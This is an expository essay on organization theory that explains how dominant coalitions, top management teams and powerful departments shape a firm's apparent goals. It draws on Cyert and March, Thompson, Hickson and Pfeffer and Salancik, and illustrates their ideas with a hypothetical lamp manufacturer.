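# Dominant coalitions and upper echelons as the setters of firm goals

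## How a business firm comes to have goals

In all but the smallest business firms, many people share the decisions about what to make and how to pay for it. These people have goals, and although the firm itself has no mind, its decisions often fit together as if it were pursuing a goal too, such as a bigger market share or safety from its creditors. Organization theory, the branch of social science that studies how firms, public agencies and other formal bodies work, offers several explanations. One group of these, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, traces a firm's apparent goals to the people or groups who hold power at the top, and traces their power to their ability to handle problems for everyone else.

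An older view treats the firm as an instrument. Somebody sets the goal, usually profit, and the departments carry it out. According to Chisholm (1986), in *Organizational adaptation to environmental change*, this view assumes that at any moment the organization has one joint preference ordering, a single ranking of all its options from best to worst, and always picks the top option. This is a strong assumption for a firm with several hundred people who disagree.

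### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, places this line at the root of the political view of organizations. Cyert and March argued that much of the conflict inside organizations stays unresolved, so a theory that assumes consistent goals will describe decisions badly. They pictured the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things but who each get enough out of the arrangement to stay in it.

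Cyert and March called what coalition members receive "side payments". Some of these are money, but many are commitments about policy. Money divides a fixed total, whereas a policy commitment changes what the firm does and therefore how much there is to divide. This is why Cyert and March saw the bargaining over side payments as the process that gives a firm its goals. Gibbons's example is a business-school dean who wins over a working majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. An outsider who later looked at the school's hiring would think the school had a goal, but the pattern would reflect the terms of the dean's deal. In a 1962 paper, March had already described the executive as a "political broker" who cannot buy off the conflict with simple payments and then get everybody to agree on one overriding aim.

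This explains how a firm could acquire goals by bargaining, but not whose demands prevail. The dean could have made the opposite promise to the other half of the faculty, and the coalition account doesn't explain why one promise won. Gibbons judges that economists have since caught up with Cyert and March on how people in organizations slant the information they pass on, but remain "distinctly behind" on coalitions.

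### A lamp maker with three departments

Suppose that a firm makes desk lamps and has $4 million to commit this year. The head of production wants long runs, on an automatic line that turns out two models for months at a stretch. The head of sales wants variety: fourteen models, in small batches. The head of finance would rather spend nothing and keep the cash. Each of them judges the plans by the one figure that their own department answers for. (The firm and its numbers are invented.)

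| Plan | Cost per lamp (production) | Lamps sold a year (sales) | Cash left over (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | $16 | 450,000 | none |
| Variety | $23 | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Hold the cash | $20 | 400,000 | $4 million |

Each head has a perfectly consistent ranking. Production puts long runs first, holding the cash second and variety last. For sales the order is variety, long runs, cash; for finance it is cash, variety, long runs. Now let the three of them vote on the plans two at a time. Long runs beat holding the cash, because production and sales both prefer them. Holding the cash beats variety, with production and finance in favor. And variety beats long runs, on the votes of sales and finance. The majority goes round in a circle, so there is no best option for "the firm" to pick. (The Marquis de Condorcet described voting circles of this kind in 1785.)

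Profit does not settle the matter, because somebody has to forecast it. The figure of 500,000 lamps comes from the sales department, which has an incentive to make it large. The other departments know this and adjust it downward. Cyert and March described both the bias in what departments report and the "interpretive adjustment" that their listeners make.

The goal the firm appears to have therefore depends on which department prevails, even with the same staff, building and market. If production prevails, a visitor two years later finds the automatic line, overtime to keep it busy and a file of refused orders for unusual colors, and concludes that the firm's main goal is to produce at low cost. If sales prevails, the visitor finds fourteen models and a crowded tool store, and concludes that the firm is pursuing market share. If finance prevails, the visitor finds old machines and a repaid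 loan, and the firm's main goal appears to be survival.

### Who is at the top, and what counts as a goal

An organization's **dominant coalition** is the people or groups who together have enough power to set its direction. The American sociologist James Thompson gave the idea its classic form in 1967 with a theory of how uncertainty determines who belongs. The **top management team** is the chief executive and other senior executives, usually those who report directly to the chief executive. An organization chart is enough to identify the team, but the coalition is harder to identify because a vice president may have no say in the firm's direction and a plant manager may have a lot.

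Researchers have often treated the top management team as the dominant coalition. Norburn and Birley (1986), in *An empirical test of upper-echelon theory*, gathered data on 953 top managers and called them the dominant coalition of 150 companies, a little over six people per company. Smith and Kofron (1996), in *Top Management Teams and Strategy Implementation*, name the dominant coalition as one of the two ideas that moved research from individual chief executives to whole top teams. Pearce, Stevenson and Porter, in *Coalitions in the organizational context*, complained that even the word "coalition" had been used inconsistently for more than 25 years. Treating the two groups as the same is understandable, because companies publish the names of their executives and nobody publishes a list of who has the power. But a study that does so assumes that the people who hold office also hold the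 power, which is one of the points in dispute.

A firm's stated goals are the ones in its charter, annual report and public statements. OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a section of a management textbook, gives the example of a university that aims to be "the school of first choice", and notes that such goals are usually ambiguous and serve to win acceptance. Kerr (1975) argues that no one is offended by such official goals, for example the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. People start to disagree over what he calls operative goals, because those specify where the money will come from.

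**Revealed goals** are the goals that an observer infers from what an organization does, as opposed to those it states. The usual evidence is budgets and investments, which need some interpretation. A department may have a big budget only because its materials are expensive, so whose budget survives a bad year is better evidence. The best evidence comes from choices on which departments conflict. Repairing a leaking roof benefits all three of the lamp maker's departments, so it doesn't show who prevails. But if the firm refuses a large order because the changeover would stop the line for two days, it has put a low cost per lamp ahead of a sale.

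Some behavior reveals no one's goal. Kerr collected cases of reward systems that encourage behavior the person giving the rewards wants to discourage. If finance runs the lamp maker and wants cash, but an old bonus scheme still pays the factory per lamp, unsold lamps can pile up. An observer who looked only at the warehouse would wrongly conclude that production was in charge.

### From uncertainty to goals

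Why would production prevail in one firm and finance in another? The theories, put end to end, suggest a causal chain:

1. Some uncertainty presses on the firm, and the groups that can deal with it gain power.
2. Powerful groups get their own people, or people like them, into the top posts.
3. The outlook of those executives shapes what they choose.
4. The choices form a pattern, which observers take for the firm's goals.

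The steps from uncertainty to power and from power to office come mainly from Pfeffer and Salancik, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They defined uncertainty as the extent to which people cannot predict what will happen. It becomes a problem only when the firm also depends on a critical resource, meaning one it could not keep going without, however little it costs. For the lamp maker, that might be a two-dollar switch that only one supplier makes. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, gives the example that a wave of new legislation should strengthen a firm's lawyers, while unstable demand and frequent product changes should strengthen its marketing and technical staff. By the same reasoning, a bank that threatens to call in the lamp maker's loan makes the head of finance powerful.

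People who have power use it to influence appointments. They favor candidates who will preserve their position, and they tend to prefer people with backgrounds similar to their own, so marketing specialists pick marketing specialists. Pfeffer and Salancik saw executive succession as the mechanism through which outside pressures affect the firm's decisions.

Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984, is the main source on how managers' outlook shapes their choices. As Bekos and Chari (2026) summarize it in *Upper Echelons Theory*, top managers' knowledge and values influence how they interpret a situation, and they base their decisions on that interpretation.

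No single theorist proposed the whole chain in this form, which is neater than the sources it draws on. Nienhüser points out that Pfeffer and Salancik offered an "essay theory" rather than a set of logically connected propositions. He also adds a path missing from their diagram, in which power outside the organization can directly affect who gets the top jobs. The lamp maker's bank, for example, could insist on a new chief executive however much power the finance department had.

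### What would count against each link

The claim that power follows uncertainty would be weakened if groups kept their power long after the problem they handled had gone away. Some of this is likely, because a department in control may have no interest in letting others notice that the environment has changed, and it can influence what information the firm collects. At the lamp maker, finance might go on opening every monthly report with the cash position for years after the firm had repaid the bank. Salancik and Pfeffer argued in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* (1977) that open political struggle tends to bring an organization into line with its circumstances, whereas authority, regulations and management information systems tend to shield it from them.

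Levinthal and Pham's *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) uses a computer model to show how strong the effect could be. In the model, a firm's three divisions each make seven yes-or-no policy choices of their own. Together they also choose a common policy, such as a core technology, and a measure for judging performance, such as sales growth or net income. A division's power, which is the weight its preference carries in these joint choices, equals its share of the firm's total performance. Each division does better on one measure than on the other, and a parameter δ sets by how much. At δ = 0 the choice of measure makes no systematic difference. At δ = 1 a division's payoffs fall between 0.5 and 1 under the measure that favors it and between 0 and 0.5 under the other.

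The simulated firm starts with a randomly chosen performance measure. When δ, the level of conflict, is above 0.5, the firm ends up keeping that measure in about 85% of runs, compared with about half if the better measure always won. The division that the initial measure happens to favor performs well by it, gains influence over the next decision, and uses that influence to keep the measure. When Levinthal and Pham replaced the bargaining with a leader who tried to do what was best for the whole firm, the leader settled on the better measure in almost every run at the same levels of conflict.

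Levinthal and Pham's simulation assumes that power follows contribution, so it cannot show that this happens in real firms. It does expose a weakness in the idea, because contribution depends on a measure that the people in power help to choose. Even with milder conflict (δ below 0.4) and a market shifting toward the divisions out of power, the coalition did not change until those divisions accounted for about 60 to 65% of the firm's total market, although the best time to change was at 50%. A defender can call this a delay, but a theory that allows any length of delay rules nothing out. A fair test requires specifying beforehand how large a problem should be enough to unseat the group in charge.

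The succession mechanism, by which a department's power helps its members reach top office, would be weak if owners often passed over powerful departments or if family ties predicted appointments better than departmental power did. For example, sales might rescue the lamp maker from a new competitor and win every budget fight for three years, and the owners might then appoint a lawyer from another industry. A researcher who finds a powerful production department and a chief executive from production also has to establish which came first, because a head of production who becomes chief executive will probably make production powerful.

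Theorists disagree most about whether executives' outlook shapes their choices. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that constraints leave individuals relatively little effect on what organizations do, and that executives mostly pass on the pressures that put them in office. Hambrick and Mason argued that executives' own experience and values partly shape the result. Suppose a production man takes over the lamp maker in the month the bank loses patience. If he hoards cash exactly as the head of finance would have done, his background has made no difference. It would also count against the executive's influence if boards chose a strategy first and then hired someone to suit it, because background and strategy would match even though the executive had changed nothing.

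In the last step, the observer infers goals from choices, and this inference can be wrong even if the earlier steps are right. The choices may have no more order than the three-way vote did. They may also reflect a constraint, such as a loan agreement that forbids new machinery, which looks like caution from the outside. Agreement inside the firm is not a reliable guide either. In nearly 80% of Levinthal and Pham's simulation runs in a stable market, all three divisions came to prefer the firm's common policy, partly because each had adapted its own policies to it. Similarly, after five years of long production runs, the lamp maker's sales staff may deal only with chain stores that order by the truckload, and would now vote against variety themselves. A better check is to infer the goal from past decisions and see whether it predicts later ones, such as which orders the firm refuses or how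 it settles a contested budget. If it predicts these no better than the slogan in the annual report does, the pattern the observer found probably never existed.

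## Thompson's dominant coalition and how uncertainty decides who belongs

Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) is the classic statement of the first link in the chain, from uncertainty to power. Much of the book consists of numbered propositions, more than ninety in all, about factories, hospitals, schools and armies. According to Miner's *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, Thompson reached them by conceptual reasoning, whereas March and Simon had based the propositions in *Organizations* (1958) on the research available at the time. The evidence for or against Thompson's argument therefore has to come from elsewhere.

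### From uncertainty to a dominant coalition

Thompson combined two older views of organizations. Some researchers considered only what helps an organization reach its goal, and assumed that one chain of command controls all of that. Others saw an organization as something that has to survive in surroundings that nobody inside fully understands. In Thompson's combined view, an organization faces uncertainty, but society expects it to act rationally, which people can only do where they have some certainty. Wenger (1985), in *Communication and Control in Organizations*, points out that Thompson kept repeating the clumsy phrase "subject to norms of rationality" to avoid implying that organizations actually behave rationally.

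The uncertainty comes from technology and from the task environment. Technology is the process that turns an organization's inputs into outputs. An assembly line is a nearly perfect technology in Thompson's sense, while a mental hospital's is very imperfect because the staff often can't tell which treatment will work. The task environment is the customers, suppliers and other outsiders who matter to the organization's goals. Managers try to shield the production process, which Thompson called the technical core, by keeping stocks, charging less in slow months and forecasting.

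Somebody has to handle the remaining uncertainty, and this gives that person discretion, which Wenger explains as the ability to let resources flow or to hold them back. Anyone who needs those resources depends on the person with discretion, and for Thompson, power consists of this dependence. But people with discretion also depend on one another, so they make deals. If all goes well, these deals produce the dominant coalition, a group small enough to understand what is going on and powerful enough to steer the whole organization.

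### Four kinds of decision

To show which uncertainties call for someone's judgment, Thompson sorted decisions by whether people are certain what causes what and which outcome they prefer.

| | Cause and effect certain | Cause and effect uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences certain** | Computational | Judgmental |
| **Preferences uncertain** | Compromise | Inspirational |

At the lamp maker, working out how many switches to order for next month's schedule is a computational decision. MDWiki's *James D. Thompson* notes that such decisions are often short-term and rest on fairly unambiguous information. If the automatic line keeps jamming, everyone wants the jams to stop but nobody knows what causes them, so the decision is judgmental. The vote over long runs, variety and cash is a compromise decision if the three departments accept the same forecasts, because they then agree on what each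 plan would do but disagree about which result they want. An inspirational decision might be whether to give up lamps for a product the firm has never made.

A computational decision gives its maker little power, since anyone with the same figures would get the same answer. With a judgmental decision, colleagues can't check the answer in advance, so they have to rely on whoever understands the problem intuitively.

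### How coalitions form

Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, transcribes the full list of propositions, including those on how individuals build coalitions. People in jobs with a lot of discretion try to keep their power at least equal to their dependence on others (9.8), and when they fall short, they look for a coalition (9.8a). Suppose the lamp maker's head of finance can block a new machine but needs sales to bring in cash and production to keep costs down. If this dependence outweighs the power to block, the head of finance needs allies. People such as the firm's safety engineer, who speak for what Thompson called a precarious value (roughly, one that everybody endorses but few would give up a sale for), join as junior partners (9.8b). Allies can also come from outside if the organization can't do without them (9.8c), so the head of finance might ally with the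 bank.

These propositions cover who will want allies, but not whom they will choose. Levinthal and Pham quote March's later suggestion that the most natural coalition consists of people who all want the same policy, because each new member adds strength without any "cost". People who want very different things from everyone else can expect to stay powerless. This adds a condition unrelated to uncertainty, so an engineer who is the only person able to unjam the line may still lose every policy argument if nobody else wants anything similar.

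The remaining propositions in this group are about change. When an organization comes to depend on different people, some coalitions are threatened and others become possible (9.9). More sources of uncertainty create more bases for power and more political positions (9.10). Decentralization also creates more positions of power, but limits how much the organization depends on each (9.10a); a firm with five regional plants can keep operating if one plant manager quits. The faster technology and the task environment change, the faster the organization's politics move and the more often its goals change (9.11). Organizations that give up future control over resources to solve a present problem make it harder to adapt later (9.12). If the lamp maker ends a switch shortage by promising one supplier all its orders for ten years, whoever is in charge in year six will still be bound by that promise.

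### Who gets in, and who runs the coalition

According to Thompson, the dominant coalition grows with the number of areas in which the organization relies on judgment (10.1). The less perfect the core technology, the more likely the coalition is to include someone who represents it (10.1a). The more varied the task environment, the more specialists in its different parts the coalition contains (10.1b). An area's representatives join the coalition when its decisions change from computational to judgmental, and leave when the opposite happens (10.2).

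A larger coalition may have more to fight about. The potential for conflict rises with how much the members, or the areas they control, depend on one another (10.3), with outside pressure to compromise on the organization's goals (10.4), and with the variety of professions represented (10.5). A larger coalition also has more pairwise relationships to keep in order, with sixty-six among twelve members compared with six among four.

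Where many people hold power, an inner circle emerges to conduct the coalition's business (10.6). An organization with dispersed power can't act without an effective inner circle (10.7), because the full coalition can ratify a compromise but can't work one out (10.8). Perhaps the most interesting idea in the book, according to Wenger, is that the coalition has itself become a complex organization and needs a dominant coalition of its own. In Wenger's reading, the inner circle sets the goals by deciding in general terms which task environment to deal with. Managers then choose the technology, and the technical staff can work in relative certainty.

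The central figure in such an organization is the person who can manage the coalition (10.9). Thompson thought that universities, urban governments and metropolitan school systems would be immobilized without a "superb politician". This fits awkwardly with the rest of the theory, because the politician need not understand the technology or any of the markets. Counting the coalition's own quarrels as another uncertainty that somebody has to handle could resolve this, but if anything can count as an uncertainty, it is very easy to find one that explains anyone's power.

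### The lamp maker twelve years on

Suppose the lamp maker started by casting its own glass shades. One in five cracked in the cooling oven, and a chemist and the works manager kept the losses down by feel. The firm sold all its lamps to department stores, which wanted much the same thing. The dominant coalition consisted of the owner, the works manager, the chemist and the head of store sales.

Twelve years later, one in every two hundred shades cracks. The right temperatures are on a card beside the oven, and a new operator learns to follow them in a week. The stores still buy the lamps, but so do hospitals that wash them in disinfectant, builders who fit out whole offices, and exporters who face different safety rules in each country.

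The near-perfect oven makes production less likely to have a place in the coalition (proposition 10.1a), because cooling the glass has changed from a judgmental task to a computational one (proposition 10.2). The chemist and the works manager should therefore leave, and specialists in hospitals, office builders and exports should enter (proposition 10.1b). The coalition would grow from four people to five, with only the owner and the head of store sales remaining from the original group.

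Thompson did not specify when these changes would happen. The works manager may hold on to power for years, for the reasons Pfeffer and Salancik gave. The process can also reverse. If hospitals need a new kind of glass, the cracks may come back, and the chemist may then return to the coalition. The effect on conflict is unclear. The four market specialists all need time on the same ovens, which should increase conflict under proposition 10.3, but with the chemist gone the coalition may include fewer professions, which should reduce it under proposition 10.5. Thompson did not explain how to weigh these effects against each other.

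The old coalition spent its money on ovens and tests, so an observer would have said that the firm's goal was flawless glass. The new one will probably spend it on samples, certificates and special fittings. Under 9.11, goals change often when conditions change fast. Varied markets can be stable, so the goals won't necessarily keep changing. If each group of customers wants next year what it wanted this year, the goals should settle down once the new coalition is in place, especially as the oven is now predictable. If export rules change every spring, the goals should keep changing too. The proposition covers only how often goals change, so we can't use it to predict whether hospitals or exports will come first.

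Levinthal and Pham argue that a reconfigured coalition can suddenly shift a firm's priorities after a long, slow change in the environment. The lamp maker's cracks may decline a little every year, while the firm's direction changes in one month, when the export specialist's vote proves decisive. *Organizational Adaptation Under Goal Multiplicity* adds that goals can also affect membership, because new goals may unsettle a coalition and force it to take in new members. If the stores insisted on a recycling target, for example, the lamp maker might have to give a say to someone who understands recycling.

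### How much of the theory follows from its assumptions

Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, translated part of Thompson's theory into first-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. They concentrated on the book's second chapter, about protecting the technical core, and derived four of its five propositions from explicit assumptions. Their derivation of proposition 2.1, that organizations try to seal off the core from outside influences, goes as follows:

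1. A complex organization has exactly one technical core, and the core is a distinct part of it.
2. The organization evaluates its core by standards of rationality.
3. It tries to reduce uncertainty for any part that it evaluates in this way.
4. Outside influences cause uncertainty.
5. So it tries to reduce the uncertainty that outside influences cause for the core, which is how Kamps and Pólos define "sealing off".

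All the proofs depend on step 3. For any organization o, part p and uncertainty u, it amounts to Part(p, o) ∧ Rational(o, p) ∧ Faces(p, u) → Reduce(o, u, p). For example, if the lamp maker judges its factory by rational standards, and the factory can't count on getting its switches, the firm will try to make the supply more certain.

Two further assumptions yield propositions 2.2 to 2.4. An organization has some control over the outside influences on its parts, and if it wants to reduce something and has control over a cause, it will try to reduce the cause. Kamps and Pólos distinguish fluctuations, such as seasonal demand, from constraints, such as a new law, and this gives four possible responses:

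| | Inside the organization | In the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluctuations** | Buffering (2.2) | Smoothing (2.3) |
| **Constraints** | Anticipating and adapting (2.4) | Negotiating |

Thompson had no proposition about negotiating, but one follows from the same assumptions. Kamps and Pólos found support for it in research on American equal employment laws, which showed that employers collectively influenced what counted as compliance. They could not derive Thompson's proposition 2.5, that organizations ration when everything else fails, because the derivation requires his later material on how the parts of an organization depend on one another.

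The proofs don't apply to what Kamps and Pólos call "atomic" organizations, which have no separate technical core. The lamp maker was atomic in the year when its founder soldered lamps in the morning and phoned the stores in the afternoon. Kamps and Pólos treat the whole of such an organization as its own core, and assume that a single influence causes a single uncertainty. The core therefore faces exactly the same uncertainty as the organization, with no managers in between to absorb any of it. They suggest that this may help explain why so many small and new firms fail.

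That explanation is weaker than the proof. They acknowledge that treating the whole firm as its core is a convention that isn't in Thompson's text. Their definitions of sealing off, buffering and the rest also apply only to a part of an organization, so by definition an atomic firm can't do any of these things for its core, even though a real founder can still stock spare switches.

The formal theory also stops well short of the dominant coalition. Its ten basic concepts include uncertainty and control over outside influences, but no people, no preferences and no power of one person over another. To get from there to proposition 10.1a, one would have to add at least that whoever reduces an uncertainty gains power over those who needed it reduced, and that this power brings a place in the coalition. These are the claims most in need of evidence. (Hickson and colleagues later built the claim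 about power into a theory of departments.)

### Does "dominant" only mean "whoever won"?

Suppose the lamp maker turns down a hospital order to protect its cash. A researcher who infers from this that finance dominates, and then explains the refusal by that dominance, is reasoning in a circle. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a similar problem about cities in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). If a town's visible leaders turn out not to be in control, a believer in a ruling elite can always suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those.

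Thompson's inner circle can also make his theory hard to disprove. If the coalition as a whole didn't make a decision, a defender can say that its inner circle did, or else the central figure. Under Proposition 10.7, an organization with dispersed power and no effective inner circle should be paralyzed. This can be tested only if there is some sign of an effective inner circle besides the organization's ability to act. Otherwise, any organization that acts would count as having one, and none could be a counterexample.

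Thompson's appeal to selection has a similar problem. As Wenger reconstructs it, an organization whose most powerful people can't handle its problems will either replace them or cease to exist. A defender of the theory can therefore answer any example of a firm with the wrong people in charge by saying that it hasn't yet replaced them or failed.

Wenger also tried out Thompson's concepts during a year of fieldwork in a British defense electronics company. In October 1983 a manager there explained that the company was heading for a loss of £110,000 on revenue of about £6 million, because it was spending whatever profit it could have made on hiring. Its goal could have been growth or later profit. Wenger analyzed the company on each premise, first as a business trying to grow and then as one trying to grow profitably. The two analyses gave different accounts of the uncertainties and dominant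 coalitions, but both were coherent. This is only one company, but it suggests that a researcher who starts from a goal can find a coalition to match it, whereas the theory is supposed to start from the coalition and explain the goal.

Still, the theory is not circular as Thompson stated it. Proposition 10.1a predicts the coalition's membership from the state of the technology, which a researcher can examine without knowing who holds power. The difficulty is to identify the members separately as well. Levinthal and Pham's model uses a division's contribution as the measure, which avoids looking at who prevailed but assumes the link that needs testing. Executives' titles and pay are other possible measures, but each has its own problems. Zhang and Greve, in *Dominant Coalitions Directing Acquisitions* (2019), start from potential coalitions, which they trace to shared experience and the recruitment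 of allies, and then study how coalitions influence which companies a firm buys. A researcher can establish shared experience before the purchase takes place.

Dahl proposed naming the supposed elite first, then looking at important decisions on which its preferences conflict with those of other groups. The same procedure would work for testing Thompson's rule. At the lamp maker, a researcher could give two competent people the same information about the oven and see whether they independently choose the same temperature. If they do, the decision is computational, and by proposition 10.2 the chemist should be out of the coalition or on the way out. The researcher would write down that prediction, with a deadline, before reading the minutes of any budget meeting. If the chemist is still winning contested decisions five years after the temperatures were posted on the card, and no new problem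 with the glass has appeared, Thompson's rule has failed for this firm.

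## How departments gain power by handling uncertainty and supplying resources

Thompson wrote mostly about individuals and the areas they represent. But a firm divides its work among departments, and some of them regularly get their way over others of the same rank. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Power within organizations* (2012), complained that researchers had been too occupied with power between people to notice this. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) tried to explain why some departments have more power than others.

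They traced the power of a **subunit**, a department or division with its own task, to the division of labor. At the lamp maker, purchasing buys the switches that production fits, so production can't do its job unless purchasing does. A **strategic contingency** is something that subunits need to do their work and that another subunit's work affects. A subunit that controls such contingencies has power over the others.

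A subunit gains control through a combination of coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace, and being central. Centrality includes pervasiveness, or how many other subunits its work connects with, and immediacy, or how quickly the organization's main work would suffer if the subunit stopped. O'Byrne, whose doctoral thesis reviews this research, points out that a subunit can have one without the other. A finance department connects with every other department through the budget, but production could continue for a while without one. A purchasing office may deal with very few people, but if it stopped, stock could run out within days.

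Three of the lamp maker's departments might compare like this:

| Department | Uncertainty it copes with | Who depends on it | Line stops without it after | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Whether the switches arrive | Production | Three days | None, since only the buyer knows the supplier |
| Finance | Whether the bank stays patient | Everyone | Two months | An outside accountant, with some trouble |
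| Packing | None | Production and sales | One day | Temporary workers |

Packing can stop the line sooner than any other department, but it has almost no power because the firm could replace its packers within days. Purchasing and finance are harder to compare. Purchasing is more immediate and harder to replace, while finance is more pervasive, and the 1971 theory has no formula for combining these factors.

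### Why coping gives power and uncertainty does not

The theory began with a footnote in an American textbook. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that the footnote mentioned a forthcoming book by the French sociologist Michel Crozier, which would suggest that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson had just accepted an invitation to set up a research team at the University of Alberta, which was then expanding with oil money, and he proposed that the team develop and test the idea.

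Crozier studied the French state tobacco monopoly, where rules settled nearly everything. According to his *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, seniority decided who got which job, and almost nobody moved from one category of staff to another. Supervisors therefore had no favors to give and no real threats to make, and workers had little to bargain with either. But the machines still broke down, and only the technical engineer and the maintenance workers could repair them. According to O'Byrne, this gave their department great power over both workers and management. The lower supervisors more or less gave up, and Crozier found that they took no pride in their work and rarely held strong opinions about anything.

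The maintenance workers had power because they could end a breakdown. The machine operators and their supervisors faced the same uncertainty about breakdowns but gained no power from it, because they could do nothing about them. Similarly, having unpredictable customers doesn't in itself make the lamp maker's sales department powerful. If the department passes every swing in orders straight on to the factory, it only makes the factory's work harder.

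Hickson and colleagues distinguished three ways of coping. The sales department could prevent the swings by signing the stores to yearly contracts. It could forecast them, so that production has time to plan. Or it could absorb them, for example by finding an exporter to take the lamps that a store has canceled. Each gives the other departments what O'Byrne calls a "pseudo certainty," which lets production plan as if demand were steady.

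A department that gains power by handling a problem each time it comes up can lose that power by solving the problem permanently. Hickson and colleagues regarded routine as the opposite of being hard to replace, because other people can learn a routine task. A program of preventive maintenance would have greatly reduced the power of the tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers. They seem to have understood this, since they worked by rule of thumb and destroyed any written documents about how to maintain the machines. Thompson's rule about judgmental decisions that become computational describes the same effect, but here the people who stand to lose can resist it.

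Crozier added that such a position is stronger when there are few other sources of uncertainty. If deliveries and wages had been unpredictable, as the machines were, the maintenance workers would have had to bargain with the people who handled them, but the monopoly's rules had removed these rivals. He also described a self-reinforcing cycle in which other groups resent the experts' privileges and press for more rules and more central control, which make the experts even more independent.

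### The test in breweries and packaging factories

Hickson's team chose small breweries, and then packaging factories, because each had the same simple structure, which would make departments easy to compare. *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (Hinings and colleagues, 1974) reports the results for 28 departments in seven firms, with engineering, marketing, production and accounting in each. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews to measure each department's influence and how far it met the conditions in the theory.

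All four conditions were associated with power. O'Byrne ranks coping with uncertainty as the most important, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. If the lamp maker resembles these firms, and its purchasing and finance departments cope about equally well, purchasing should have more say, because being able to stop the production line this week would matter more than being connected with every department.

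Seven firms is a small number for ranking four conditions, especially because departments within a firm are not independent cases (if marketing has the most influence in a brewery, accounting can't). Immediacy may also matter more in firms that move a physical product through a plant than in a law firm. Hickson was modest about the theory's originality and thought it had become popular because it "draws together the intuitively obvious" in a form that people could use and remember.

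It is also unclear whether a department's power comes from its exchanges with each of the other departments or from its place in the whole flow of work. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, compared the two explanations and found support for the second, not the first. Suppose that the lamp maker's finance department can delay purchasing's invoices, and purchasing has little that finance wants. If power came from exchanges between pairs of departments, finance should dominate purchasing. But production depends on purchasing, sales depends on production, and sales brings in the money that finance manages, so purchasing may have more power than its exchanges with finance suggest.

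### Grants, prestige and budgets at a university

In Pfeffer and Salancik's version of the argument, a department has power if it supplies a critical resource and can decide, at least partly, whether to do so. O'Byrne considers the two versions compatible insofar as the supply of a resource is uncertain. But they differ in emphasis. A department that brings in the same large grant every year isn't obviously coping with much uncertainty, but losing the money would hurt the organization.

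Universities suited this research because their departments all do roughly the same things and leave records. In *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) measured departments' power at the University of Illinois by interviewing department heads and by counting the seats each department had held on the major university committees. The two measures agreed well enough for them to conclude that a researcher could study an organization's politics from its archives, without interviews.

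People also seem to know who has power. Salancik and Pfeffer asked ten department managers at an insurance company to rank 21 of their colleagues by influence. The managers hardly disagreed about who belonged in the top five and the bottom five.

A companion study by Salancik and Pfeffer, *The Bases and Use of Power in Organizational Decision Making* (1974), examined where the departments' power came from. The best predictor was a department's ability to win outside grants and contracts, followed closely by its national prestige and the relative size of its graduate program. Grants helped the whole university, so other departments needed what the grant winners brought in. But the sources of power depend on which resources a university relies on. According to O'Byrne's review of the later university studies, student numbers also gave departments power where they brought in key resources.

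In their budget study, Pfeffer and Salancik found that more powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after controlling for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Power also weakened the link between budget and workload over the years. When student demand fell in a weak department, its budget tended to fall too, whereas a strong department's budget depended much less on demand.

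So a budget that favors research over teaching may, like the hiring by the dean in Gibbons's example, show only who won the arguments.

The interviews alone would be weak evidence for this, because a department head may call another department powerful because it has just received a lot of money. The committee seats are a useful check, since they don't depend on anyone's impression, but they don't settle whether power led to the money or the reverse. A department with a big budget can hire more well-known professors, who win more grants and sit on more committees. Pfeffer and Salancik's controls make it less likely that size or quality explains the result, but money and power may still have been increasing each other for decades before anyone measured them.

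### When power gets used

A powerful department doesn't win every decision, and often has no reason to use its power. In *Power in Organizations* (1981), Pfeffer named three conditions under which people can be expected to use power to decide a matter. They must depend on each other, so that what one department gets or does affects another. Resources must be scarce. And people must disagree about what they want or how to get it.

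The lamp maker's $4 million meets all of these conditions. If production and sales were separate companies with their own money, neither would care what the other bought. With $40 million, the firm could buy the automatic line, set up a workshop for small batches and still keep cash in reserve. And if everybody wanted the cheapest lamp and accepted the same forecasts, an accountant could calculate the best choice. Pfeffer added that the issue has to be important enough to bother with, and that power has to be dispersed. An owner who holds all the power can make the decision alone.

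The Illinois studies fit the claim about scarcity. Salancik and Pfeffer compared several kinds of funds that the university gave departments. Departmental power mattered most in allocating graduate fellowships, the scarcest and most critical of these funds, and made no difference for summer faculty fellowships, the least scarce and critical. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, likewise found that coalition politics was easiest to see in a university's budget when resources were relatively scarce.

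This can mislead anyone testing whether departments have power. In a good year, the budget may follow workload so closely that power seems to play no part. The researcher has to wait for a bad year or study something that every department wants but only a few can get.

### How departments hold on to power

Departments can stay powerful after the problems that made them powerful have passed by using their power to influence its original sources.

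Information is one such resource. O'Byrne retells a case from Andrew Pettigrew's research, in which people inside a firm disagreed about which new computer equipment to buy. One of them handled communication between the internal rivals, the outside suppliers and the board. The board heard good things from this person about one option and bad things about the others, and chose accordingly. Nobody had to threaten anyone, and the board members presumably thought they had made up their own minds.

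Holding posts can preserve a department's power in a similar way. A department that fills the seats on a budget committee has a say in next year's budget even if it no longer handles the firm's worst problem. Pfeffer's *Managing with power* discusses how people change an organization's structure to consolidate their power. At the lamp maker, the head of finance could use the quarrel with the bank to create a committee that approves all spending above $5,000. Two years after the loan is repaid, production would still need the committee's approval to buy a new conveyor belt.

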